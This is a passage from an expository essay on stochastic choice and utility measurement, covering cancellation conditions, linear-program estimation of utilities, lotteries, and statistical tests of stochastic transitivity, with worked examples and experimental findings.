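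We still need to check that the resulting numbers rank all pairs correctly, including pairs of jars that never coincide with a mark on the ruler. To sketch the argument, suppose that u(b) − u(c) is larger than u(d) − u(e). On a fine enough ruler, we can shrink the first gap to the nearest marks inside it and stretch the second to the nearest marks outside it, and the first will still span more steps. The quadruple condition puts gaps between marks in the right order, so P(b,c) is greater than P(d,e).

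We use solvability again to show that equal gaps give equal probabilities. Suppose the utility gaps from b to c and from d to e are equal and positive, but P(b,c) is greater than P(d,e). Then some jar with slightly lower utility than b would be chosen over c with a probability between the two. Its utility gap from c would be smaller than the gap from d to e, but the probability of choosing it over c would be larger than P(d,e), which we have just ruled out.

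Psychophysicists used bisection long before anyone wrote down these axioms. Suppes and Zinnes complain that most of them omitted the checks that would justify it. For example, if $11 is the midpoint of $10 and $12.10, $12.10 the midpoint of $11 and $13.31, and $13.31 the midpoint of $12.10 and $14.64, then $12.10 should also be the midpoint of $10 and $14.64. An experimenter can test this directly, and if it fails, the numbers she has assigned do not form a scale.

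Once the standard sequence has passed such checks, she can use it as a chemist uses a set of standard weights, an analogy from Suppes and Zinnes. She can place a new jar on the scale with only a few comparisons, though the spacing of the marks limits the accuracy. The dollar amounts only label the jars, so the procedure would work equally well for tones or colours.

### Why only the zero and the unit are arbitrary

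The experimenter made two free choices, the starting jar and the probability 0.6. We can prove that the choice probabilities determine everything else about the scale. Suppose that v is another function whose differences rank all the pairs correctly. Let β = v(a₀) and α = v(a₁) − v(a₀). Since P(a₁,a₀) is greater than P(a₀,a₀), α is positive.

1. All steps of the standard sequence have the same probability, so v must increase by α at each of them. Therefore v(aₙ) = αn + β, which is αu(aₙ) + β.
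2. If m is the midpoint of a and b, then v(a) − v(m) = v(m) − v(b), so v(m) is the average of v(a) and v(b). The same is true of u. So if v = αu + β holds at a and b, it also holds at m, and hence at every mark on the ruler, however fine.
3. Any other alternative b lies between two marks whose utilities are 1/2ᵏ apart. Both v(b) and αu(b) + β lie between the v-values of those marks, so they differ by at most α/2ᵏ. We can make k as large as we like, so they are equal.

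Conversely, if u works, so does αu + β, because β cancels when we subtract and α scales every difference equally. Suppes and Zinnes note that this half of the argument uses no axioms, so no additional axiom about the ranking of pairs could fix the zero or the unit.

A second experimenter who used 0.7 instead of 0.6 would find $12.20 and $14.89 as her first two jars above $10. Each of her steps equals 2.09 of the original steps, so multiplying her utilities by 2.09 gives the first experimenter's scale.

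### When there are only a few alternatives

This method can fail at the first step for a list of twenty wines, because there may be no wine that beats another with probability exactly 0.6. Narens (1974) remarks that measurement theorists construct sequences for infinite sets and solve systems of inequalities for finite sets.

Balance and the quadruple condition are enough for a difference representation of a finite set if the experimenter can select alternatives so that neighbours in the ranking are equally spaced. Suppes and Zinnes call this a finite equal difference system, and its scale is unique up to its zero and unit. These conditions are not enough for an arbitrary finite set.

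This example uses six wines, three ordinary ones (x, y and z) and three better ones (x′, y′ and z′). The table gives the probability that someone chooses the wine in the row over the wine in the column.

| | y′ | z′ | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x′ | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| y′ | | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| z′ | | | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| x | | | | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| y | | | | | 0.55 |

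No utility function fits these probabilities, even though they satisfy monotonicity and, for every choice of four wines, the quadruple condition. The step from y to x has the same probability as the step from z′ to y′, and the step from z to y has the same probability as the step from y′ to x′. A utility function would therefore have to make the gap between x and z equal to the gap between x′ and z′, since each consists of a 0.60 step and a 0.55 step. Equal gaps require equal probabilities, but the probabilities for these gaps are 0.64 and 0.65.

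Monotonicity does not detect the problem because the two steps come in the opposite order in the two groups, but double cancellation, which involves six alternatives, does. On a continuous set, the quadruple condition would have been enough to detect it, because solvability would have supplied further wines, and some set of four wines would have violated the condition.

### Scott's cancellation conditions

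In 1964 the logician Dana Scott gave conditions that are both necessary and sufficient for finite sets. They generalize the trick of adding inequalities until the utilities cancel. Take any n comparisons

P(a₁,b₁) ≥ P(c₁,d₁), …, P(aₙ,bₙ) ≥ P(cₙ,dₙ).

If a utility function exists, the i-th comparison implies that u(aᵢ) + u(dᵢ) ≥ u(bᵢ) + u(cᵢ). Suppose each alternative appears as often among the a's and d's as among the b's and c's. Then the two sides have the same total when we add up all n inequalities. None of the inequalities can be strict, because even one would make the left-hand total larger. The cancellation condition of order n requires all n comparisons to be equalities whenever the alternatives balance in this way.

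The quadruple condition is a case of order 2. Its two comparisons are P(a,b) ≥ P(c,d) and P(b,d) ≥ P(a,c). Since the alternatives balance, P(b,d) cannot be strictly greater than P(a,c). Monotonicity and double cancellation are cases of order 3. The choice probabilities for the six wines violate the condition of order 3.

These conditions are sufficient by a standard theorem about linear inequalities. If a finite system of such inequalities has no solution, we can multiply some of them by whole numbers and add the results to get the contradiction 0 > 0. If we list each comparison as many times as its multiplier, the list violates one of the cancellation conditions. So if all the cancellation conditions hold, the system has a solution, which is a utility function.

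We might hope that order 3, or at least some fixed order, would always be enough. Scott and Suppes (1958), in *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement*, had already proved that it isn't. Their construction for ten alternatives begins with the scores

1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and 1024, 1032, 1034, 1050, 1054.

The steps within the lower group are 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the steps within the upper group are 8, 2, 16 and 4. The same four lengths appear in a different order, and both groups span 30 points. Let the choice probabilities depend on the score differences, with one disruption: the top of the upper group beats its bottom slightly more often than the top of the lower group beats its bottom. (To respect the quadruple condition, 1054 must also beat 31 slightly more often than 1024 beats 1.)

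No utility function fits all ten alternatives, because the four equal steps force the two spans to be equal. But if we remove any one alternative, a utility function fits the remaining nine. Removing one of the four end points eliminates the comparison between the two spans. Removing an alternative from inside a group merges two steps, so some step in the upper group no longer has to match anything and can be stretched. Every condition that involves nine or fewer alternatives therefore holds, and an experimenter who checked all sets of four, or even all sets of nine, would find no violation.

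Scott and Suppes extend the construction to sets of any size, so no finite list of conditions of the form "for all a, b, c, …" can pick out the finite sets that have a difference representation. In *Measurement*, a lecture published in 1972, Suppes contrasts this with simple rankings, which can be verified by checking the alternatives three at a time. Measuring differences as well as order requires checking larger groups as the set grows. For a set of a given size, finitely many conditions suffice, but there are far too many to check one by one.

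### Finding the utilities with a linear program

Fortunately, a computer can test all the cancellation conditions at once by looking for the utilities directly. The problem is a linear program, which means maximizing a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. The unknowns are the utilities and a margin t. The program maximizes t subject to:

- u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d) + t whenever P(a,b) > P(c,d),
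- u(a) − u(b) = u(c) − u(d) whenever P(a,b) = P(c,d),
- u = 1 for the best alternative and u = 0 for the worst.

The margin is there because linear programs cannot handle strict inequalities. If the largest possible t is positive, the utilities represent the probabilities. If t cannot be positive, or if the equalities contradict one another, no utility function exists. Solvers can usually report the multipliers that prove this, which identify a set of comparisons that violates one of Scott's conditions. For the six wines, the set would contain two equalities between short steps and the inequality between 0.65 and 0.64.

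The program needs only the comparisons between neighbours in the ranking of pairs, because the others follow from them. Ten alternatives have 45 pairs, so if no two probabilities are equal, the program has 45 inequalities, 44 between neighbours and one that puts the lowest probability above one half.

Here is an example with four alternatives:

| Pair | Choice probability |
|---|---|
| a over d | 0.89 |
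| a over c | 0.86 |
| a over b | 0.77 |
| b over d | 0.71 |
| b over c | 0.65 |
| c over d | 0.57 |

We set u(a) = 1 and u(d) = 0. Each comparison between neighbouring rows then restricts u(b) and u(c).

| Comparison | Restriction |
|---|---|
| P(a,d) > P(a,c) | u(c) > 0 |
| P(a,c) > P(a,b) | u(b) > u(c) |
| P(a,b) > P(b,d) | u(b) < 1/2 |
| P(b,d) > P(b,c) | u(c) > 0 |
| P(b,c) > P(c,d) | u(c) < u(b)/2 |
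| P(c,d) > 1/2 | u(c) > 0 |

Together, they allow any u(b) between 0 and 1/2 and any u(c) between 0 and u(b)/2. For example, we could set u(b) = 0.45 and u(c) = 0.20, or u(b) = 0.10 and u(c) = 0.01. The gap between b and c is a quarter larger than the gap between c and d in the first case, and nine times as large in the second. We can draw a strictly increasing link through the six probabilities for either pair of values, so we cannot use the data to choose between them.

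If the link is known to be logistic, however, utility gaps of 1.2 from b to a, 0.6 from c to b and 0.3 from d to c reproduce all six probabilities to two decimal places. Rescaling the utilities so that u(d) = 0 and u(a) = 1 puts u(b) at about 0.43 and u(c) at about 0.14.

With a logistic link, we don't need a linear program. Suppes and Zinnes give one alternative an arbitrary positive strength, then find the strength of each other alternative by multiplying that number by its odds of beating the first. If d has strength 1, then a, b and c have strengths of 8.09, 2.45 and 1.33. The logarithms of the strengths are the utilities, and after rescaling, u(b) is 0.43 and u(c) is 0.13. The small discrepancy in u(c) comes from rounding the probabilities.

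The linear program gives nearly the same answer, with a largest possible margin of 1/7, u(b) = 3/7 and u(c) = 1/7. This is a coincidence, because the program uses only the order of the probabilities and would return the same utilities for any other table with that order. If the six probabilities were 0.86, 0.85, 0.82, 0.57, 0.55 and 0.52, from top to bottom, the program would still put b at 3/7 and c at 1/7, but a logistic link would put them at about 0.17 and 0.06. When the link is unknown, reporting the whole range of each utility is more informative. We can find this range by maximizing and then minimizing the utility under the same constraints.

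Exact equalities between probabilities can also determine a finite scale. *Unique finite difference measurement* (1988) studies how many scales become unique when enough equalities between differences fix all the steps up to a common unit. Four alternatives have three steps, so two independent equalities are needed. With u(a) = 1 and u(d) = 0, if P(a,b) equalled P(b,d) and P(b,c) equalled P(c,d), then u(b) would have to be 1/2 and u(c) 1/4. Without enough equalities, as Scott and Suppes point out, two scales for the same finite set need not be related by a change of zero and unit.

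### What the scale measures

The scale we built from jars of coins measures how well the chooser can tell amounts apart, which psychologists call discriminability. The step from $10 to $11 is as large on this scale as the step from $100 to $110, because she picks the fuller jar 60 times out of 100 in both cases. She would presumably still rather gain $10 than $1. If we print the amounts on the jars, she will pick the larger sum every time, although she wants the money no more than before.

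Discriminability is harder to tell from strength of preference when the options are wines or political candidates, because no label would show which one the chooser really prefers. Scott and Suppes let the scale represent either. In their intended interpretation, the closer two options are in sensation or utility, the closer their choice frequency is to one half.

Baccelli and Mongin reject inferring strength of preference from choice frequencies. Their main argument is that a utility scale can only mean what the axioms behind it are about. The axioms for stochastic choice are only about how often someone chooses one thing over another, so the theorem cannot show that a larger utility gap is a stronger preference. This seems right, because choices between the jars satisfy every axiom, yet the resulting scale doesn't measure how much the chooser wants the money.

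They add that stochastic choice theory was meant for people who either have no stable preference ordering or have one but make mistakes in acting on it, and that it would be strange to attribute an ordering of preference differences to such people. This is less convincing for people who make mistakes, because someone could have strong and weak preferences and make fewer mistakes when the preference is strong. Her choice frequencies would then track strength of preference, but only because of a psychological fact about her mistakes, which we would have to establish separately.

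Baccelli and Mongin also cite a case that the statistician Leonard Savage put to Duncan Luce in a letter. A boy hesitates between a pony and an ordinary bicycle, leaning slightly towards the pony. He also hesitates between the pony and a better bicycle, leaning slightly towards the bicycle. But he never hesitates between the two bicycles. If hesitation indicates a small difference in utility, two small differences add up to a large one. Luce and Suppes discussed the case at length and admitted that they could not fully accommodate it.

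This is a strong case, but mainly against the axioms. Suppose that the boy's two close choices have probabilities of 0.52 and that he picks the better bicycle over the ordinary one with probability 0.99. These three numbers have a difference representation, with utilities 2, 1 and 0 and an oddly steep link. The representation fails when we add a third bicycle, slightly worse than the better one, which he rejects in favor of the better one with probability 0.52. By the quadruple condition, this third bicycle has the same utility as the pony, so he should choose it over the ordinary bicycle with probability only 0.52. But he would surely take it almost every time, so he has no utility scale of this kind, and the question of what it measures doesn't arise.

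To test whether choice frequencies track strength of preference for a chooser who does satisfy the axioms, we would need another way to measure strength. Suppes and Winet suggested using trades in 1955. In their example, a housewife owns a toaster and a waxer, and can trade the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. Her choice between the two trades indicates which improvement she values more, and does not depend on how often she wavers. Suppes also used gambles and choice frequencies, but Baccelli and Mongin consider trades the only one of his approaches that yields preference differences from choices. An experimenter could build one scale from trades and another from choice frequencies, then check whether they agree apart from their zero and unit. But when Luce and Suppes reviewed the field in 1965, they knew of no experiment that had measured utility differences by trades.

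Even if the two scales agreed, describing them in terms of differences would still be partly a convention. Let v = e^u. Then u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d) exactly when v(a)/v(b) ≥ v(c)/v(d), so ratios of v rank the pairs in the same order as differences of u. We can raise v to any positive power or multiply it by any positive number without changing the ranking. Suppes and Zinnes make a similar point about weighing. We normally add the numbers for two weights when we put them in the same pan, but we could exponentiate all the numbers and multiply them instead, and they would fit every measurement equally well.

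Baccelli and Mongin describe u as only "relatively cardinal" for this reason: it is unique up to zero and unit once we decide to represent the data by differences. They don't think this prevents a utility function from representing preference differences. Both formats give the same answer about which of two gaps is larger and how many equal steps separate two alternatives, but the shape of the utility function can differ between them. For the jars, u is proportional to the logarithm of the amount of money, apart from a constant, so each extra dollar adds less than the one before. In the ratio format, the scale is the dollar amount itself, so each extra dollar adds the same amount. Both versions fit all the choice probabilities, so these choices cannot establish that money has diminishing marginal value.

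## Using lotteries to fill the gaps between alternatives

An experimenter with only three wines may have no fourth wine to put between them, but she can offer lotteries over the three. Let aλb be the lottery that gives a with probability λ and b otherwise. As λ rises from 0 to 1, the lottery changes from b into a, so even two wines generate a continuum of alternatives. Debreu's theorem can then apply to the lotteries.

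Lotteries are most useful when the chooser's utility is linear, which means that

u(aλb) = λu(a) + (1 − λ)u(b).

Under the expected utility hypothesis of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the utility of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. If P(a,b) = 0.80, P(b,c) = 0.65 and P(a,c) = 0.88, and we set u(a) = 1 and u(c) = 0, the choice probabilities show only that u(b) lies between 0 and 1/2. To find u(b), the experimenter offers a choice between b and aλc, a lottery that gives a with probability λ and c otherwise, and adjusts λ until the person chooses each half the time. If this happens at λ = 0.31, then u(b) = 0.31. The experimenter doesn't need to know the link function, because every symmetric link turns a utility gap of zero into a probability of one half.

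This method requires an assumption about risk. Someone who dislikes gambling might want a 40% chance of a before she gave up b, and the experimenter would then overestimate u(b). Lotteries also don't determine whether utility gaps are differences or ratios. Baccelli and Mongin point out that the exponential of expected utility ranks lotteries exactly as expected utility does. In the ratio format, with v = e^u, the value of aλb is the weighted geometric mean of v(a) and v(b), and every prediction stays the same.

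Lotteries provide a second way to measure utility gaps, and it may disagree with the one based on choice frequencies. Suppose the chooser with the coin jars cares only about expected money, so she treats a coin toss between the $10 jar and the $14.64 jar like a jar containing $12.32. The midpoint based on choice frequencies was $12.10, so she picks the toss over the $10 jar with probability 0.71, but the $14.64 jar over the toss with probability only 0.68.

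### Davidson and Marschak's experiment

Davidson and Marschak worked with money wagers that have two equally likely outcomes. Their theory requires such a wager to be a midpoint by choice frequencies as well:

P(a, a½b) = P(a½b, b).

If this and the quadruple condition both hold, and the alternatives form a continuum, the utility of the wager is the average of u(a) and u(b).

A single choice between two such wagers compares two utility gaps. Someone who prefers an even chance of a or d to an even chance of b or c must have u(a) + u(d) > u(b) + u(c), which rearranges to u(a) − u(b) > u(c) − u(d). If the two ways of measuring gaps agree, then P(a,b) ≥ P(c,d) exactly when P(a½d, b½c) ≥ 1/2. Davidson and Marschak call this a strong principle and did not test it directly. Instead, they tested whether comparisons between wagers, and between utility gaps, were transitive. They never offered a sure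 sum of money, in case their subjects liked or disliked gambling for its own sake.

The subjects were 17 students from an elementary logic class at Stanford, who each made 319 choices over three sessions. They started with a stake of $2, and the experimenters played out 107 of the chosen wagers for small sums. To decide a wager, the student rolled a die with one nonsense syllable on three faces and another on the other three. The opening choices checked that the students treated these dice as fair. This set of three choices compares utility gaps, with outcomes in cents:

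| First wager | Second wager | What choosing the first wager implies |
|---|---|---|
| −6 or +24 | +5 or +13 | The gap from 13 to 24 is larger than the gap from −6 to 5 |
| +13 or +38 | +24 or +31 | The gap from 31 to 38 is larger than the gap from 13 to 24 |
| +5 or +31 | −6 or +38 | The gap from −6 to 5 is larger than the gap from 31 to 38 |

A student who picks the first wager all three times, or the second all three times, has made circular choices. Each student faced 76 sets of this kind and 76 others that paired three wagers in every possible way.

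In a pilot study, subjects almost always repeated their earlier answer when they saw the same pair again, apparently from memory. Davidson and Marschak therefore offered no pair twice, so they could not estimate choice probabilities from frequencies and counted cycles instead. A student who chose at random would complete a cycle in a quarter of the sets, or 19 out of 76. To get a prediction for students who satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, they assumed that all the combinations of probabilities it permits are equally likely, which gives 10.45 cycles out of 76.

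The students averaged 7.9 cycles for wagers and 8.1 for utility gaps. (The paper's text wrongly gives the percentages, 10.4 and 10.7, as numbers of cycles, and so reports a close match with the prediction of 10.45.) Under a rule with a 10% chance of error in either direction, 15 of the 17 students satisfied strong transitivity for wagers, and 15 satisfied it for utility gaps. Cycles became rarer with practice, falling from about 13% of sets in the first session to 7% in the third.

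Simple habits could also have kept the number of cycles low. A student might always take the wager with the higher expected winnings, or the one with the wider spread. Davidson and Marschak looked at the sets in which the first two choices made a cycle possible, and predicted that the third would avoid it. They were right 81.6% of the time, compared with 72.2% for a prediction based on expected winnings and 69.0% for one based on each student's usual taste for spread.

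This is decent evidence that the students had something like a utility function for wagers. It is much weaker evidence that their choice probabilities depended on utility differences, because the rival hypothesis was random choice. Anyone who usually picks the wager with the higher expected utility will produce few cycles, whatever the shape of the noise.

### One axiom for each part of the representation

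Lotteries let Ryan use each axiom for a separate purpose. His axioms apply to any set of alternatives that contains all the mixtures of its members.

| Axiom | Condition | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | P(a,b) + P(b,a) = 1 | A symmetric link |
| Continuity | As λ changes, aλb cannot go from beating c more than half the time to losing more than half the time without passing through one half | Linear utility, together with mixture independence |
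| Mixture independence | If P(a½c, b½c) > 1/2, then P(a, a½b) > 1/2 and P(a½b, b) > 1/2 | Linear utility |
| Symmetry | P(a, aλb) = P(bλa, b) | Dependence on utility differences |
| Strict stochastic transitivity | Strong stochastic transitivity holds, and if P(a,b) and P(b,c) are both above 1/2, P(a,c) is larger than either | A strictly increasing link |
| Solvability | Debreu's condition, applied to lotteries | A continuous link |

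Mixture independence requires that if a½c does better than b½c, the same ranking holds when a or b replaces the shared part c. Without the symmetry axiom, the other axioms give a simply scalable model with linear utility, P(a,b) = F(u(a), u(b)).

Symmetry then makes F depend only on the difference between the two utilities. Suppose four lotteries have utilities p, q, r and s, with p the highest, s the lowest, and p − q = r − s. Let a be the lottery with utility p and b the one with utility s. For some λ, the mixture aλb has utility q. Swapping the weights gives bλa, which lies as far above b as aλb lies below a, so its utility is r. Symmetry gives P(a, aλb) = P(bλa, b), so F(p,q) = F(r,s).

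Symmetry fails for the earlier chooser whose probabilities are 1/2 + x²(x − y)/2 if the scores are chances of winning a single prize. Her utility is linear, but she picks the certain prize over a 7/8 chance with probability 0.5625, and a 1/8 chance over no chance with probability only 0.501. Two outcomes, winning and not winning, are enough to detect this.

Two earlier theorems fit into this scheme. Blavatskyy's *Stochastic utility theorem* (2008) characterized choice probabilities that are a non-decreasing function of the difference in expected utility, so the link can have flat stretches. His model includes people who make mistakes at a constant rate, however large the utility gap. Dagsvik characterized the version with a strictly increasing and continuous link. His *Axiomatization of Stochastic Models for Choice under Uncertainty* (2006), a discussion paper that became a journal article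 in 2008, proposed probabilistic versions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

Blavatskyy used strong stochastic transitivity, continuity and an independence axiom. Dagsvik used the quadruple condition, solvability, an Archimedean axiom and a different independence axiom: if P(a,b) ≥ P(a′,b′), then P(aλc, bλc) ≥ P(a′λc, b′λc). Ryan shows that both models satisfy balance, continuity, mixture independence and symmetry. Adding strong stochastic transitivity to these four axioms gives Blavatskyy's model, while adding strict stochastic transitivity and solvability gives Dagsvik's.

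### Common consequences

Blavatskyy's independence axiom is common consequence independence:

P(aλc, bλc) = P(aλd, bλd).

Both lotteries in a pair give the same alternative, c, with probability 1 − λ; otherwise, one gives a and the other gives b. Changing c should not affect the choice probability. This follows if utility is linear and choice probabilities depend only on utility differences, because the difference between the lotteries is λ(u(a) − u(b)) for any c.

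The economist Maurice Allais gave the best-known counterexample in 1953. Let a be $1 million and let b be a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Mixing each with an 89% chance of $1 million gives a choice between $1 million for certain and a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Mixing each with an 89% chance of nothing instead gives a choice between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people choose the certain $1 million in the first case and the chance of $5 million in the second.

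A few such answers could be noise, so a test of the axiom must allow for it. Loomes and Sugden (1998), in *Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice*, had participants answer every problem twice and compared how often they chose one lottery over another when the shared part changed. They could pool participants because, if the two probabilities are equal for each person, the two average proportions must be equal too. Ryan reports that their data "firmly reject" the axiom.

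This rejection does not show which assumption is false. Suppose two people each choose between a certain prize and a half chance of it, and then between a half chance and no chance. Common consequence independence requires each person to choose the better chance with the same probability in both choices.

- One of them has linear utility and the noise from Ryan's example. She picks the better option with probability 0.75 in the first case and 0.56 in the second.
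- The other has logistic noise that depends on utility differences, but assigns a utility of 4p² to a chance p of winning. Her probabilities are 0.95 and 0.73.

Both people violate the axiom in the same direction, one because of her noise and the other because of her utility.

Ryan proposes also testing symmetry, which is common consequence independence restricted to cases where the shared part is a or b itself. If the full axiom fails but symmetry holds, he attributes the failure to linear utility and not to difference-based noise. He is right about linear utility if balance, continuity and strong stochastic transitivity hold. Under those conditions, mixture independence and symmetry together would imply the full axiom, so mixture independence must have failed, and no model with linear utility can fit, whatever its noise. Symmetry, unlike mixture independence, can be tested on pooled data,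 which is useful because experimenters rarely give the same person the same problem more than three times.

The acquittal of difference-based noise is less secure. Suppose that choice probabilities depend on differences in some utility V, which need not be linear, through a strictly increasing link. Symmetry with λ = 1/2 then gives

V(a) − V(a½b) = V(a½b) − V(b),

so every even-chance lottery has the average of the two utilities. If V is continuous, it must be linear, and common consequence independence holds after all. So someone who satisfies symmetry but violates the full axiom has no continuous difference representation of any kind. Ryan's verdict works for links with flat stretches. A person who picks her preferred lottery nine times out of ten, however large the gap, satisfies symmetry as long as every mixture ranks between its two components, and many nonlinear utilities have that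 property. If symmetry fails too, as it does for both people in the example above, the test leaves both suspects standing.

Other evidence counts against both assumptions. Loomes and Sugden found that difference-based noise predicts too many violations of dominance, which are choices of a plainly worse lottery. When that lottery is only slightly worse, the utility gap is small, so the model predicts many mistakes, but people rarely make them. Loomes and Sugden also found what they call a bottom edge effect, which concerns lotteries with no chance of the best prize and counts against the utility assumption. Ryan says no known stochastic form of expected utility is consistent with this effect, although he describes the reasoning as convincing rather than formal.

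Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (1998), in *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice*, compared whole models instead of single axioms, using two samples of 46 people who each faced 90 pairs of lotteries. The best-fitting model dropped both assumptions. It used rank-dependent utility, meaning that people weight an outcome's probability according to how good the outcome is compared with the others, and it attributed noise to preferences that vary from one choice to the next, plus occasional mistakes. Deviations from expected utility shrank with experience, as cycles had in Davidson and Marschak's experiment. *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory* used 100 choices per person, with lotteries modelled on Loomes and Sugden's design, and classified a majority of subjects as rank-dependent.

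Noise can explain some apparent violations of expected utility. In the common ratio effect, people who prefer a safe prize to a riskier, larger one switch when the chances of both are reduced by the same factor. This reduction also narrows the utility gap, so even with linear utility the choice probability moves towards one half. Blavatskyy noted in a 2007 draft that his axioms allow a common ratio effect but not a common consequence effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) reanalysed existing experiments with a test they prove is unbiased under the standard models of stochastic choice, and still found the common ratio effect to be very common. I think noise alone is therefore unlikely to reconcile linear utility with the evidence.

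### Averaging utilities or averaging probabilities

Even if we know the utilities of a, b and c and the link, we need a rule to predict how often the lottery M = aλb beats c. Under expected utility, we average the utilities and then apply the link:

P(M,c) = F(λu(a) + (1 − λ)u(b) − u(c)).

The alternative is to apply the link to each outcome and average the probabilities:

P(M,c) = λP(a,c) + (1 − λ)P(b,c).

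The second rule is correct if someone draws the outcome of M before the person chooses, so that she faces a or b rather than M itself. Some methods for training language models on preferences also average probabilities this way.

With a logistic link and utilities u(a) = 4, u(b) = −1 and u(c) = 0, the two rules give:

| Chance of a in the lottery | Averaging utilities | Averaging probabilities |
|---|---|---|
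| 0 | 0.269 | 0.269 |
| 0.3 | 0.622 | 0.483 |
| 0.5 | 0.818 | 0.625 |
| 0.8 | 0.953 | 0.839 |
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.982 |

At a 30% chance of a, the rules disagree about which option the person usually picks. Averaging utilities counts the large utility of a in full. Averaging probabilities counts a as a certain win at most, so a would contribute almost the same amount if its utility were 40.

The rules can agree by coincidence, for example when a and b are equally likely and lie equally far above and below c. For them to agree on every lottery, the link must satisfy

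F(λx + (1 − λ)y) = λF(x) + (1 − λ)F(y)

for all the utility gaps x and y that occur against the same alternative. This makes F a straight line, and since F(0) = 1/2, it has the form F(z) = 1/2 + kz. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so no utility gap can be larger than 1/(2k). A linear link is therefore possible only if utility is bounded.

Someone who averages choice probabilities over a lottery's prizes may fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly when she chooses between sure things and still have no utility function for lotteries. Suppose M is an even chance of a prize with utility 2 or one with utility −2, and c is a sure thing with utility 0. She picks M over c half the time, so any difference representation would have to give them the same utility. But she picks c over a sure prize with utility 2 with probability 0.12, and M over that prize with probability 0.26, because half the time M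 yields a prize that is just as good.

She also illustrates the problem with Ryan's test. Her choices satisfy symmetry, since P(a, aλb) and P(bλa, b) both equal λ/2 + (1 − λ)P(a,b), but they violate common consequence independence. If u(a) = 1 and u(b) = 0, she picks a½b over b with probability 0.62. If the shared half is a prize with utility 10 instead of b, the probability falls to 0.56. On Ryan's reading, these results would rule out difference-based noise as the cause of the violation, but no difference representation fits her choices between lotteries.

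## Testing the axioms on observed choices

An experimenter can test for a difference representation using ordinary alternatives, without lotteries and without assuming a link. It makes sense to start with the weakest condition, because a failure there rules out all the stronger models too. The table states each condition as a check on the observed shares. In it, "a beats b" means the person chose a at least half the time when offered only a and b.

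| Condition | Check on the shares | What a genuine failure rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | If a beats b and b beats c, then a beats c | Any utility function that ranks alternatives by majority choice |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | In that case, a's share against c is at least the smaller of the other two shares | Moderate utility, explained below |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | In that case, a's share against c is at least the larger of the other two shares | Simple scalability and every difference representation |
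| Strict stochastic transitivity | Strong transitivity holds, and a's share against c is larger than both others if both exceed one half | Simple scalability and every difference representation |
| Quadruple condition | If a's share against b is at least c's share against d, then a's share against c is at least b's share against d | Every difference representation |
| Monotonicity | If two successive steps are each at least as large as their counterparts, so is the combined step | Every difference representation |

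Ryan credits Tversky and Russo with proving that simple scalability holds if and only if balance and strict transitivity both hold. With finitely many alternatives, an experimenter can therefore test simple scalability without finding a utility function. In practice she can test only strong transitivity, because no sample is large enough to distinguish two equal probabilities from two that differ very slightly.

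### Three pairs with 50 choices each

Suppose one person chooses 50 times from each of three pairs.

| Pair on offer | First chosen | Share for the first |
|---|---|---|
| a or b | 34 | 0.68 |
| b or c | 41 | 0.82 |
| a or c | 35 | 0.70 |

These shares satisfy weak and moderate transitivity but not strong transitivity, because a beats b but does worse than b against c. If the shares were the true probabilities, no difference representation could exist.

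Observed choice shares are only estimates, so they can violate an axiom that the true probabilities satisfy. If all three true probabilities were 0.70, strong transitivity would hold, yet a's share against c would fall below at least one of the others in about 62% of samples. A Bradley–Terry chooser with P(a,b) = P(b,c) = 0.55 and P(a,c) = 0.60 would produce the same apparent violation in about 41% of samples. Weak transitivity can also appear to fail by chance. Someone who is indifferent between all three alternatives produces a cycle of majorities a quarter of the time, ignoring ties. Ten alternatives contain 120 triples, so an experimenter who only counts violations will nearly always find some.

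Order-constrained inference allows for this by measuring how much worse the fit to the data becomes when we impose the axiom. For strong transitivity, assuming the ranking a, b, c, it works as follows.

1. Without the axiom, the best-fitting probabilities are the observed shares.
2. With the axiom, P(a,c) must be at least as large as the other two. The best fit leaves P(a,b) at 0.68 and moves P(b,c) and P(a,c) to their average, 0.76.
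3. Twice the logarithm of the ratio of the two likelihoods is 1.99.
4. We compare this number with its distribution when the axiom only just holds, which here means that all three probabilities are equal.

The usual chi-square distribution is wrong for the last step, because some samples satisfy the axiom by chance and give a statistic of zero. With three equal probabilities, the statistic is zero in a third of large samples. It follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom in half of them, and with two degrees of freedom in the remaining sixth. This mixture exceeds 1.99 about 14% of the time, so a shortfall of 12 percentage points is weak evidence against strong transitivity. With the same shares from 200 choices per pair, the statistic would be 7.96, and a value at least that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

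*Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, a study of roundworms choosing between odours, uses simulation to account for sampling error. For each set of three odours, it draws 10,000 sets of preferences from normal distributions around the measured values and classifies each draw by the strongest form of transitivity it satisfies. For the counts above, this method classifies about 7% of draws as strong, 52% as moderate and 41% as weak. The 7% is not a p-value, because if the three true probabilities were equal, strong transitivity would hold, yet the method would classify only a third of the draws as strong on average.

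### Evidence for transitivity and evidence against it

The choice of null hypothesis matters when testing weak transitivity. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne developed a likelihood-ratio test whose null hypothesis is that transitivity holds. With three alternatives, such a test rejects transitivity only if the observed majorities form a cycle and each is significant on its own, because reversing any one of them would restore transitivity. With 50 choices per pair, a majority must include at least 32 to be significant at the 5% level.

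An experimenter with few data will rarely reject this hypothesis, so her failure to reject it is poor evidence that people are transitive. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, reverses the roles and takes as the null hypothesis that transitivity fails. The statistic measures how badly the data fit the nearest intransitive pattern. For our counts, there are two ways to create a cycle:

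- Lowering P(a,c) from 0.70 to one half costs 8.2 on the likelihood-ratio scale.
- Lowering both P(a,b) and P(b,c) to one half costs 28.8.

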